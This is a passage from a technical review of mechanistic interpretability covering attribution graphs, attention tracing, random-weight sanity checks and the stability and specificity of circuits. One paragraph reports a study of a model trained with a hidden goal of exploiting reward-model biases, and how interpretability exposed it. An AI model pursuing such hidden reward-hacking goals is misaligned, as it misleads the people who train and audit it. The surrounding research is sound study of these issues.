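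They did the same for 36+59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 suppressed the later features for the last digit but left those for the sum's approximate size mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the answer was 91. The graph correctly predicted which part of the calculation would break, but not always the resulting digit.

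These tests are coarse. They usually change several features at once and check only the direction of the effects, and the researchers typically report the range of layers with the largest effect. The researchers often had to set features to negative values because setting them to zero didn't change the answer enough. One feature in the acronym graph had only a minor effect on the answer at −1 times its normal value and a clear effect only at −5 times. Such a result shows that a feature can influence the answer, but not how much it contributed in the ordinary run.

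### How well influence predicts ablation

Ameisen and colleagues also ran more systematic tests on 20 prompts. They ablated (switched off) each feature in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A feature's influence through all paths predicted the size of the change better than its direct edge to the answer did, and the direct edge predicted it better than the feature's activation did. This supports using influence to decide which nodes to prune.

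Across pairs of features, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the relative change in the second feature after the first was ablated. Influence has no sign, so the comparison used the absolute size of the change and does not show whether the graph correctly distinguishes excitation from inhibition. Each ablation also covered the feature's own layer and the next two, where constrained patching guarantees the direct effects, so some of the agreement probably results from the patching method.

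In a more demanding test that compares the models as wholes, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model, subtracted each model's unperturbed activations, and compared the two differences layer by layer. One layer after the change, the two differences had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4.

To see what these figures mean together, let $u$ be the original model's response and $v$ the replacement's, with $v$ being $r$ times as long as $u$. Dividing the squared error by the squared length of $u$ gives

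$$\frac{\|v-u\|^2}{\|u\|^2} = 1 + r^2 - 2r\cos\theta$$

With a cosine of 0.8 and equal lengths, the error is 0.4. If the replacement's response were twice as long, the error would be 1.8, which is worse than the error of 1 from predicting no change.

The disagreement grows in later layers. The direction of the response becomes gradually less accurate, but its size can be far off, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happens because the normalization divisors are frozen and cannot adjust when a change makes a vector longer.

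The researchers describe the predictions as reasonably good a few layers after a change and much worse many layers after it. A long path through a graph therefore needs more experimental support than a short one. These results may be too favourable, because the researchers froze attention in both models and so excluded any error from changes in attention.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested a multi-step explanation of how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from a prompt to its answer. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It might have worked out that the state is Texas and then named its capital, or it might have memorized a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

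The graph contains both routes. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features for saying a capital. The Texas and say-a-capital features then promote "Austin". But direct edges also run from Dallas features to Austin features. Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of these interventions:

| Intervention | Effect on other features | New answer |
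|---|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" fall, "say a capital" barely changes | Other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" fall, "Texas" barely changes | – |
| Suppress "say a capital" | – | Words that are not capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | – | Sacramento |

For the last row, they built a graph for the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and identified its California features. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones.

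The swap is the strongest of these tests. Almost any damage could stop a model from answering "Austin", but random damage is unlikely to make it answer with California's capital when the prompt mentions only Dallas. The result shows that the model can use the state represented by these features to find the capital. It does not show how much of the ordinary answer comes through this route, because there is also a direct route and the researchers chose how strongly to change the features. Swaps to places that are not US states needed larger changes.

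A test on poetry adds a control for position. The model Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features and activated one for "green", at one position at a time. The intervention changed the probability of the final word only at the line break, as the graph implied. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied.

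The size of a feature's attribution does not always predict the effect of intervening on it. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model trained to pursue a hidden goal of getting higher scores from reward models (systems that score answers during training) by exploiting their known biases. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, features for the biases contributed only weakly to this answer, less than other recipe features did. Yet pushing the bias features to negative values changed the answer to "vegetables".

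### What frozen attention leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that frozen attention made their graphs "essentially useless" on many prompts. For example, on the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that Haiku outputs "Sally" because information reaches the end of the prompt from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt, but not to the knowledge that 1945 is correct.

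Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this. A head's attention score, before the softmax, is a product of the residual stream at the query position (the word that is looking) and at the key position (the word it looks at). If sparse autoencoders split both streams into features, the score splits into pairs:

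$$s = \sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\,\big(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\big) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations of features at the query and key positions, $v_i$ and $v_j$ are their directions, and $W_{QK}$ is the head's fixed query–key matrix. Each term is the amount by which one pair of features raises or lowers the score.

Researchers also need to know which attention heads carry each edge. This is hard with transcoders because the number of routes between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. If each layer has ten heads and a route can pass through one of them or skip them all, five layers allow $11^5 = 161{,}051$ routes. Kamath and colleagues therefore drew edges only between adjacent layers, using autoencoder features in each layer, and computed each head's share of an edge.

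On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, earlier heads copy information from "Aunt" to "Sally", which activates a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. Later heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from what these later heads could match at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted common names for aunts instead.

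They had to change roughly 3 to 10% of all heads to get this effect. When they froze the remaining heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many, so they suspect that other heads compensate when some stop attending to the name.

Kamath and colleagues also explained why Haiku completes the French for "the opposite of 'small' is" with "grand". The relevant heads respond partly to features for "opposite" at the query position. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model began to predict "petit" itself and French synonyms for it. On the multiple-choice question, the heads matched features that mark an answer as correct. The researchers tested this by suppressing those features at option B and adding them at A or C.

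The extension is limited because the scores explain only part of the attention pattern, as words compete for attention in the softmax. If two names have scores of 3 and 1, the first gets 88% of the attention they share. A feature that adds 2 to both scores contributes a large term to each, but the first name still gets 88%. Kamath and colleagues can list the scores for every position but have no automatic way to find which competing words are important.

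With autoencoders instead of transcoders, gradients through MLP layers are only local estimates, as in attribution patching. The researchers accepted this because the alternatives they tried built up larger errors across layers.

Others have continued the work on attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the query–key space into interpretable parts and measures how much of each attention score they leave unexplained. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduces an interactive tool for studying individual attention heads.

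### Error nodes and silent features

Error nodes sometimes hide the part of the computation that matters. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request, written in scrambled letters, for password-stealing software, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Scrambled text is unlike most of the transcoder's training data, so graphs are least reliable on the unusual inputs that a safety researcher may care about most.

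Graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature being off can determine the answer. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. These are active by default, and features for familiar people suppress them. Suppose one of these default features receives +3 from its default inputs and −5 from a feature for Michael Jordan. Its pre-activation is −2, so its activation is zero. The model answers because this feature is off, but the graph does not show the feature.

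Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan and an unknown "Michael Batkin", and looking at features active on at least one prompt. This is the same idea as a pair of clean and corrupted prompts, and it requires researchers to guess which contrast matters. Ameisen and colleagues also suggest looking for inactive features that switch on when a single other feature is ablated, which would not require that guess.

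### The choice of examples

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though this is a subjective judgement and they say the success rate is hard to quantify. The published cases are successes, and even in these the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. These cases are evidence that Haiku can plan a rhyme or reason in two steps, but not that it usually does.

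Labels are another source of error. Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels exactly on addition by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Even there, they had mistaken a feature that detects "6 plus 9" for one that detects any sum ending in 5. Such a check isn't possible for most subjects. Features can also be narrower than their labels suggest. No single feature was active on all twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", so a group labelled "say 'during'" may contain different features on each prompt.

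An attribution graph can expose reasoning that a model's answer does not reveal, as it did for the model with the hidden goal. But Lindsey and colleagues warn that a safety audit using this method could well miss a dangerous computation, so failing to find one would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

### Replications in other models

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, reported replications in 2025. Several of them had developed the original method, so their report is not a wholly independent check. By the time of the report, users had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring language model features.

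Researchers also found the Dallas result in Gemma-2 2B, which is much smaller than most commercial models. The model's graph includes both the step through Texas and a direct path from Dallas to Austin. In Llama 3.2 1B, researchers found features that mark where a clause ends. The model uses them on fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", which could continue with "he was arrested" or "was discarded". Changing these features changed the continuation.

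The joint report also identifies a problem that better reconstruction may not solve. Other researchers have presented evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry, but attribution graphs of addition show separate features for particular combinations of digits. Transcoder training preserves the information in an activation but not its geometry, so a transcoder may split one smooth structure into many separate features. A graph of 57+39 also covers only that calculation, so researchers have to compare many graphs to find the general method.

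Closer agreement in output does not guarantee better graphs. When researchers fine-tuned the transcoders for GPT-2 to match the original model's predictions, the divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20. But the replacement score, the share of influence that the graph traces back to the prompt, also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

Another way to check attribution graphs is to build one for a task whose mechanism is already known. The interpretability company Goodfire did this in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. It trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features on GPT-2 Small and built a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier research had found neurons that make years after the starting year more likely and years before it less likely.

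The graph's most influential features were relevant to the task, but they worked differently:

- The top feature for the answer "18" promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year. It would promote 62 even after 1790.
- Another feature contributed only when the starting year ended in a number from 06 to 14, and a third only when it ended in 11.
- The feature ranked 14th of 137 promoted small numbers, which is the opposite of what the task requires.
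- A feature that promoted even numbers after odd ones ranked 6th of 146 for the answer "20".

Goodfire chose all these features from a single prompt, which may explain why some are so specific to 1711. Combining many prompts might have produced something closer to the known circuit. The comparison also measured only each feature's direct contribution to the output, without interventions. It shows that the method finds readable features for a task without much manual work, but it doesn't establish whether GPT-2 computes the answer as the graph suggests.

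### Graphs of an image generator

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) applied the method to diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image over several steps. They trained transcoders for FLUX.1 schnell, a model that processes text and image in separate streams connected by attention. Each graph explains one feature at one step, not the whole image, and takes about 40 minutes to build. Because the graph breaks down the feature's pre-activation, it can also explain why a feature is inactive.

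Mazur and colleagues tried to reduce the bias from choosing clear examples. They explored about 150 graphs and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the later intervention succeeded. For ten experiments, raters compared images made with and without an intervention, not knowing which was which. Five of these experiments had three raters, whose agreement was good (a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect), but the other five had only one.

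One experiment tried to overcome the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour. Changing features chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing the same number of features chosen because they were active together with the target. The second comparison matters because a strong enough change to almost any set of related features might alter a picture.

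Mazur and colleagues judged the final image, so the effect had to persist through 41 later blocks that the graphs do not cover. The colour result held in a related model, FLUX.1 dev, and was in the same direction in a third, SD3.5-medium. Another AI model was the only rater for those two models.

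## Random and stability controls applied to circuits

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps by replacing a network's learned weights with random ones. Researchers can apply the same test in circuit tracing, both to the features that make up a circuit and to the scores used to select them. Several groups have tested features this way, but the scores remain largely untested. Other studies keep the trained model and check whether the same circuit appears when the prompts or settings change.

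### Features of random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomized copies of those models. In one set of copies, they replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained word embeddings and randomized the rest. They also used versions of the models from before training. As a control, they kept the trained weights but gave each word a new random embedding every time it occurred.

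A language model then scored the features. It read passages that activate a feature, wrote a description of the feature, and used that description to judge whether the words marked in other passages were ones that activate it. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for trained and randomized models overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The scores distinguished trained from randomized models better in the smallest models.

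A likely reason is that language is already sparse before a network processes it. Suppose an activation is $x = Dz$, where $z$ records which few words or concepts are present and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

This step changes the directions but not $z$. If "rabbit" has its own direction in the embeddings, it still has one afterward, and a feature for "rabbit" is easy to describe. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks may also make their inputs sparser. They did not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

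The features of trained and random models did differ in one respect. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as abstract features should, while in the random models they remained tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average interpretability score does not prove that the features reflect learned computation. Because of this difference, they do not claim that autoencoders fail on trained models. They also note that an autoencoder may correctly describe the simple computation a random network performs. A reviewer made the same point in 2018 about edges in the maps of untrained image networks.

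The result limits what readable features in an attribution graph can show. Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoder features blind with autoencoder features from a trained model. Showing that training produced the patterns would also require a comparison with features from a randomized model. Transcoders might do better than autoencoders on that test because they have to imitate a layer's computation, but Heap and colleagues did not test transcoders.

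A random-weights control can distinguish trained from untrained models. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) and other circuit studies use random edges as a control. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) instead randomized whole models and looked for features in their raw activations, without an autoencoder. The detection score, for which 0.5 is chance, was 0.80 in the trained Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.61 in the random version. The scores were 0.76 and 0.60 for Gemma 3-4B, and 0.84 and 0.68 for Mistral 7B. None of the 175 features tested reached the threshold of 0.75 in the random Qwen or Gemma model, but 11 did in the random Mistral. The control used only one random seed.

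Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the transformer trained and randomized part of the autoencoder, so their study is related to Heap and colleagues' but does not replicate it. In one baseline, the features' directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the encoder weights, which determine what activates each feature, stayed random. A third allowed the directions to move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of where they started. These are the main scores:

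| | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted editing of the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third baseline is only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start $r$ can be written as $0.8r + 0.6u$, where training can set $u$. Its similarity to a useful direction can reach 0.6, whereas two random directions in a space as large as Gemma-2-2B's typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Good scores from this baseline show that small movements away from the random start are enough, but they don't show that learning is unnecessary.

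Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. A small reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses.

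### Recomputing a circuit with random weights

A brief search found no study that randomizes a language model's weights layer by layer and recomputes its edge scores or attribution graphs. It is therefore unknown whether these methods would pass the 2018 test.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such comparisons should be routine. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent responses to emotion because they had not corrected for testing many brain regions. The paper reports that some activations in a randomly initialized BERT similarly correlated with the sentiment of film reviews. A standard correction for multiple tests removes such weak correlations. Effects that are larger than chance but no larger than those in a random network are harder to detect, and finding them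 requires comparison with a random network.

The proposed test applies the same analysis to the trained network and to $B$ random ones. If the trained network gives the strongest result, the p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 random networks are enough to reach $p = 1/21 \approx 0.048$. Comparisons that require less compute include randomizing one block of layers, rotating the residual stream at random, or using a partly trained model.

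For circuits, faithfulness would be a poor result to compare between the trained and random models. Suppose a random model's logit difference is 0.02 on the clean prompt and −0.01 on the corrupted one. A circuit that gives 0.02 has a faithfulness of $(0.02 + 0.01)/(0.02 + 0.01) = 1$, although the model can't do the task and its preference is meaningless. A more useful test would compare the two models' rankings of edges and report the logit differences before normalization.

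In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured how much the circuits for different prompts shared components over the course of OLMo-2-1B's training. This overlap peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined, although the model's accuracy was around chance for most of training. This suggests that a circuit's recurrence across prompts is not evidence that the model has learned the task.

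### Where the two prompts coincide

Gradient times input can look like the photograph because the photograph is one of its two factors. In attribution patching, the gradient is instead multiplied by the difference between the activations on the two prompts. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed correcting attribution patching with a few real patches, define a component's score as a derivative along this difference. The score is therefore zero wherever the difference is zero, regardless of the model's weights. Checking the estimate against a real patch cannot reveal that the weights had no effect on the score, because the real patch also gives zero.

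In the models discussed here, a position's activations depend only on the text up to that position. The two prompts about John and Mary are identical through "When John and Mary went to the store,". If we count each word and the comma as one token, the first 9 of the 14 positions must score zero in any such model, trained or random.

These zeros can make unrelated networks look alike, as black backgrounds did for MNIST digits. Suppose two networks give unrelated scores to the other five positions. When we rank the positions by absolute score, the nine zeros tie at rank 5 in both networks and the other five positions take ranks 10 to 14, so the expected rank correlation is 0.94. The expected correlation is zero if we leave out the nine positions, or if we keep the signs and positive and negative scores are equally likely.

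The analogy with photographs is incomplete, however, because an activation difference inside the network depends on the weights below it, whereas a photograph doesn't depend on the weights at all. If researchers randomized a model from the top down, the differences in the lower layers would keep their trained values, so the scores could stay similar. Randomizing from the bottom up would change these differences too. Scores for whole heads or edges are also less affected by this problem than scores for positions, because a head works at every position and its activations will usually differ at some of them.

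Several controls could separate the effect of the prompts from learned structure:

- Compare signed scores, and only at positions where the prompts can produce different activations.
- Rank components by the size of the activation difference alone, without the gradient. This would play the part that the edge detector played in 2018. If it found equally faithful circuits, the gradient would have added little.
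- Run the same prompts through random networks with the same architecture.
- Vary which detail of the prompt changes, since a component that responds only to the shared part is invisible with any single pair.

Random edges are a weaker control. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* compared circuits for recognizing living things with random sets of edges of the same size in four models. When the circuits first reached 85% faithfulness, the random sets were 86 to 94 percentage points behind, so size alone doesn't explain the circuits' faithfulness. But many random edges carry almost the same signal on both prompts, so a ranking by activation difference alone might also have beaten them easily.

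Methods without corrupted prompts still have this problem to some extent. Zhang and colleagues use gradients with respect to weights to find circuits from paraphrases. In a linear layer, the gradient for a weight is the activation entering it multiplied by the gradient coming back from the output. Because the activation is again one of the factors, a random-weights control would be useful here too.

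### Inaccurate, non-unique and unspecific circuits

A circuit can depend on learned weights and still mislead. Its scores may be inaccurate, other circuits may work equally well, or the circuit may serve many tasks besides the one under study. These faults need different tests, and more accurate scores remove only one of them:

| Fault | Test | Does exact patching remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| An edge's score is inaccurate | Compare the score with a real patch | Yes |
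| Several circuits work equally well | Repeat the search, then test each circuit on the others' prompts | No |
| The circuit is not specific to its task | Remove the circuit and measure other tasks | No |

If either of two attention heads can supply a name, a circuit with one head and a circuit with the other may both be faithful. Measuring each head perfectly would not make either circuit the only correct one. If both heads also supply names in many unrelated tasks, neither circuit is specific to the task.

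Shi and colleagues introduced hypothesis tests for circuits in 2024. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls them the closest existing version of the testing it recommends. However, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that these tests evaluate the faithfulness of a fixed circuit. They do not show whether a second search would find the same circuit.

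### How circuits vary with the data and settings

Méloux and colleagues tested how much a circuit depends on the examples used to find it. They drew 100 resampled datasets from the original one and used EAP-IG to find a new circuit for each. They used three tasks, indirect-object identification (IOI), subject-verb agreement and Greater-Than, in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

In GPT-2 Small, the exact effect of each edge varied across individual prompts even without gradient error, with a standard deviation often about half the mean. When the effects were estimated with edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

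Averaging over prompts reduces this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. That is accurate enough to identify an edge far above the cutoff for inclusion, but not to decide which of hundreds of edges near the cutoff to include. Small errors can therefore change much of a circuit without changing its strongest edges.

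Méloux and colleagues measured the overlap of two circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 72 have an index of $72/128 = 0.56$. They also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's top prediction differs from the full model's. These are the averages:

| Change to the data | Overlap | Circuit error |
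|---|---|---|
| Resampling one dataset | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

The rows are not fully comparable. Two resamples of a dataset should differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size, so the large gap between the first two rows suggests that their set-ups differed in some other way. The paraphrasing experiment also left out subject-verb agreement, a task on which circuits in one Llama model had errors of about 0.75.

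The circuits also depended on the settings. On Greater-Than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, six of seven settings produced circuits with errors of 0.19 or 0.20, but their sizes ranged from 10 to 28 edges. The smallest shared only three edges with the 28-edge circuit, an overlap of 0.086. This is good evidence that different circuits can perform equally well. On IOI, the overlap also fell as low as 0.071, but every circuit's predictions differed from the model's on at least 69% of prompts, so none works well enough to count as an alternative explanation.

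Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. The circuits for recognizing living things had overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0, but over only three discovery sets. The measure also counts every edge equally, so a circuit with a stable core and a changing periphery could fall below the threshold.

### Different edges, same computation

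Low overlap does not show that two circuits compute different things. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this on a copying task, in which a model reads "A B C D … A B C" and must continue with "D". They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and from a mixture of all frequencies. They ran three searches for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits. They used ACDC, which tests edges by patching them instead of estimating the effect from gradients, so gradient error cannot explain the differences between circuits.

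The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. But edges found in only one band also helped with tokens from the others. In all models above 70 million parameters, the edges common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also gave no reliable evidence that the models use separate computations for each band.

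To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Direct ablations confirmed that the transformers used different components for each rule, and the circuit tests detected the difference. This makes the negative result on copying more convincing, but differences could still exist between features inside a head or MLP layer, which the circuits could not show.

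The difference between circuits also depends on how researchers evaluate them. Some evaluations keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, including edges the search discarded, which can make the circuit look faithful. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping these edges raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Even the rule for breaking ties can make two circuits appear to match. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) used learned masks instead of gradient scores to study transformers trained to choose steps in formal proofs. A dense model and a sparse one, with 75% of its weights set to zero, seemed to share most of their ten highest-ranked attention heads, but the overlap fell sharply when they broke ties at random. Suppose 20 heads have equal scores in both models. Choosing the first ten by index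 number gives a perfect match, while choosing ten at random for each model gives five shared heads on average, a Jaccard index of about a third. When Sheng and Fu compared groups of connections, the overlap was sometimes close to a random baseline.

### One circuit from two mechanisms

The opposite mistake is to read one faithful circuit as one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed prompts from two tasks and ran EAP-IG on the combined dataset. One task was addition. The other was entity binding, where the model reads which object is in which box and must name the object in a given box. These are the faithfulness scores in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for circuits with 5% of the edges:

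| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits each fail on the other task's prompts, but the mixed circuit does well on both. Of its edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit looks like a combination of the two circuits rather than a general mechanism, and measuring its faithfulness does not reveal this.

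Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They made variants of each task by changing its syntax, complexity or subject matter, then tested pairs of variants to see whether each one's circuit worked on the other. Both circuits transferred in 43 of 136 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. Only the last group is strong evidence of different mechanisms, since a one-way failure may mean that an easier variant uses only part of a larger mechanism. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for those that transferred one way, so overlap would not have predicted whether a pair transferred one way or both.

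Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by their edge scores before averaging, then finding a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses and test them by transfer. This precaution is sensible because the groups come from the same attribution scores whose reliability is in question.

### Whether a circuit is specific to its task

Li and Subramani directly tested whether circuits are specific to their tasks, using EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP) on six tasks in five models, with 1,000 prompts per task. For each prompt, they kept the top 10% of components, then defined the task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of the prompts. They removed each circuit by setting its activations to zero and compared the loss of accuracy on its own task with the average loss from removing the other five tasks' circuits.

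With whole heads and MLP blocks as components, the circuits were consistent across prompts. The task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the components in a single prompt's circuit with EAP-IG, and 78.4% with RelP. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit with EAP-IG, and by 5.4 points more with RelP.

This may be largely because the circuits contain so many MLP blocks. In the two Gemma-2 models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. Each model has 234 components, including 26 MLP blocks, so a circuit with 10% of the components would contain at least 21 of those blocks. A model without most of its MLP blocks will probably fail at any task. The necessity test is also hard to interpret in these models, because too few MLP blocks remain outside the circuit to form a random control set with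 the same composition.

The result was reversed for individual neurons. Removing a task's own neuron circuit damaged that task far more than removing another task's circuit, but the task circuit contained a median of only 3.9% of the neurons that EAP-IG marked as important for a single prompt, and 4.5% with RelP. This low consistency doesn't mean that the neurons were chosen at random, because removing the small shared set still hurt performance.

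Circuits differed more between methods than between tasks. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 at the level of heads and MLP blocks, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. Li and Subramani also report preliminary evidence that circuits made of learned features, too, fail to be both consistent and specific. Anyone who plans to remove an unwanted behaviour by disabling its circuit should therefore first measure the effect on unrelated tasks.
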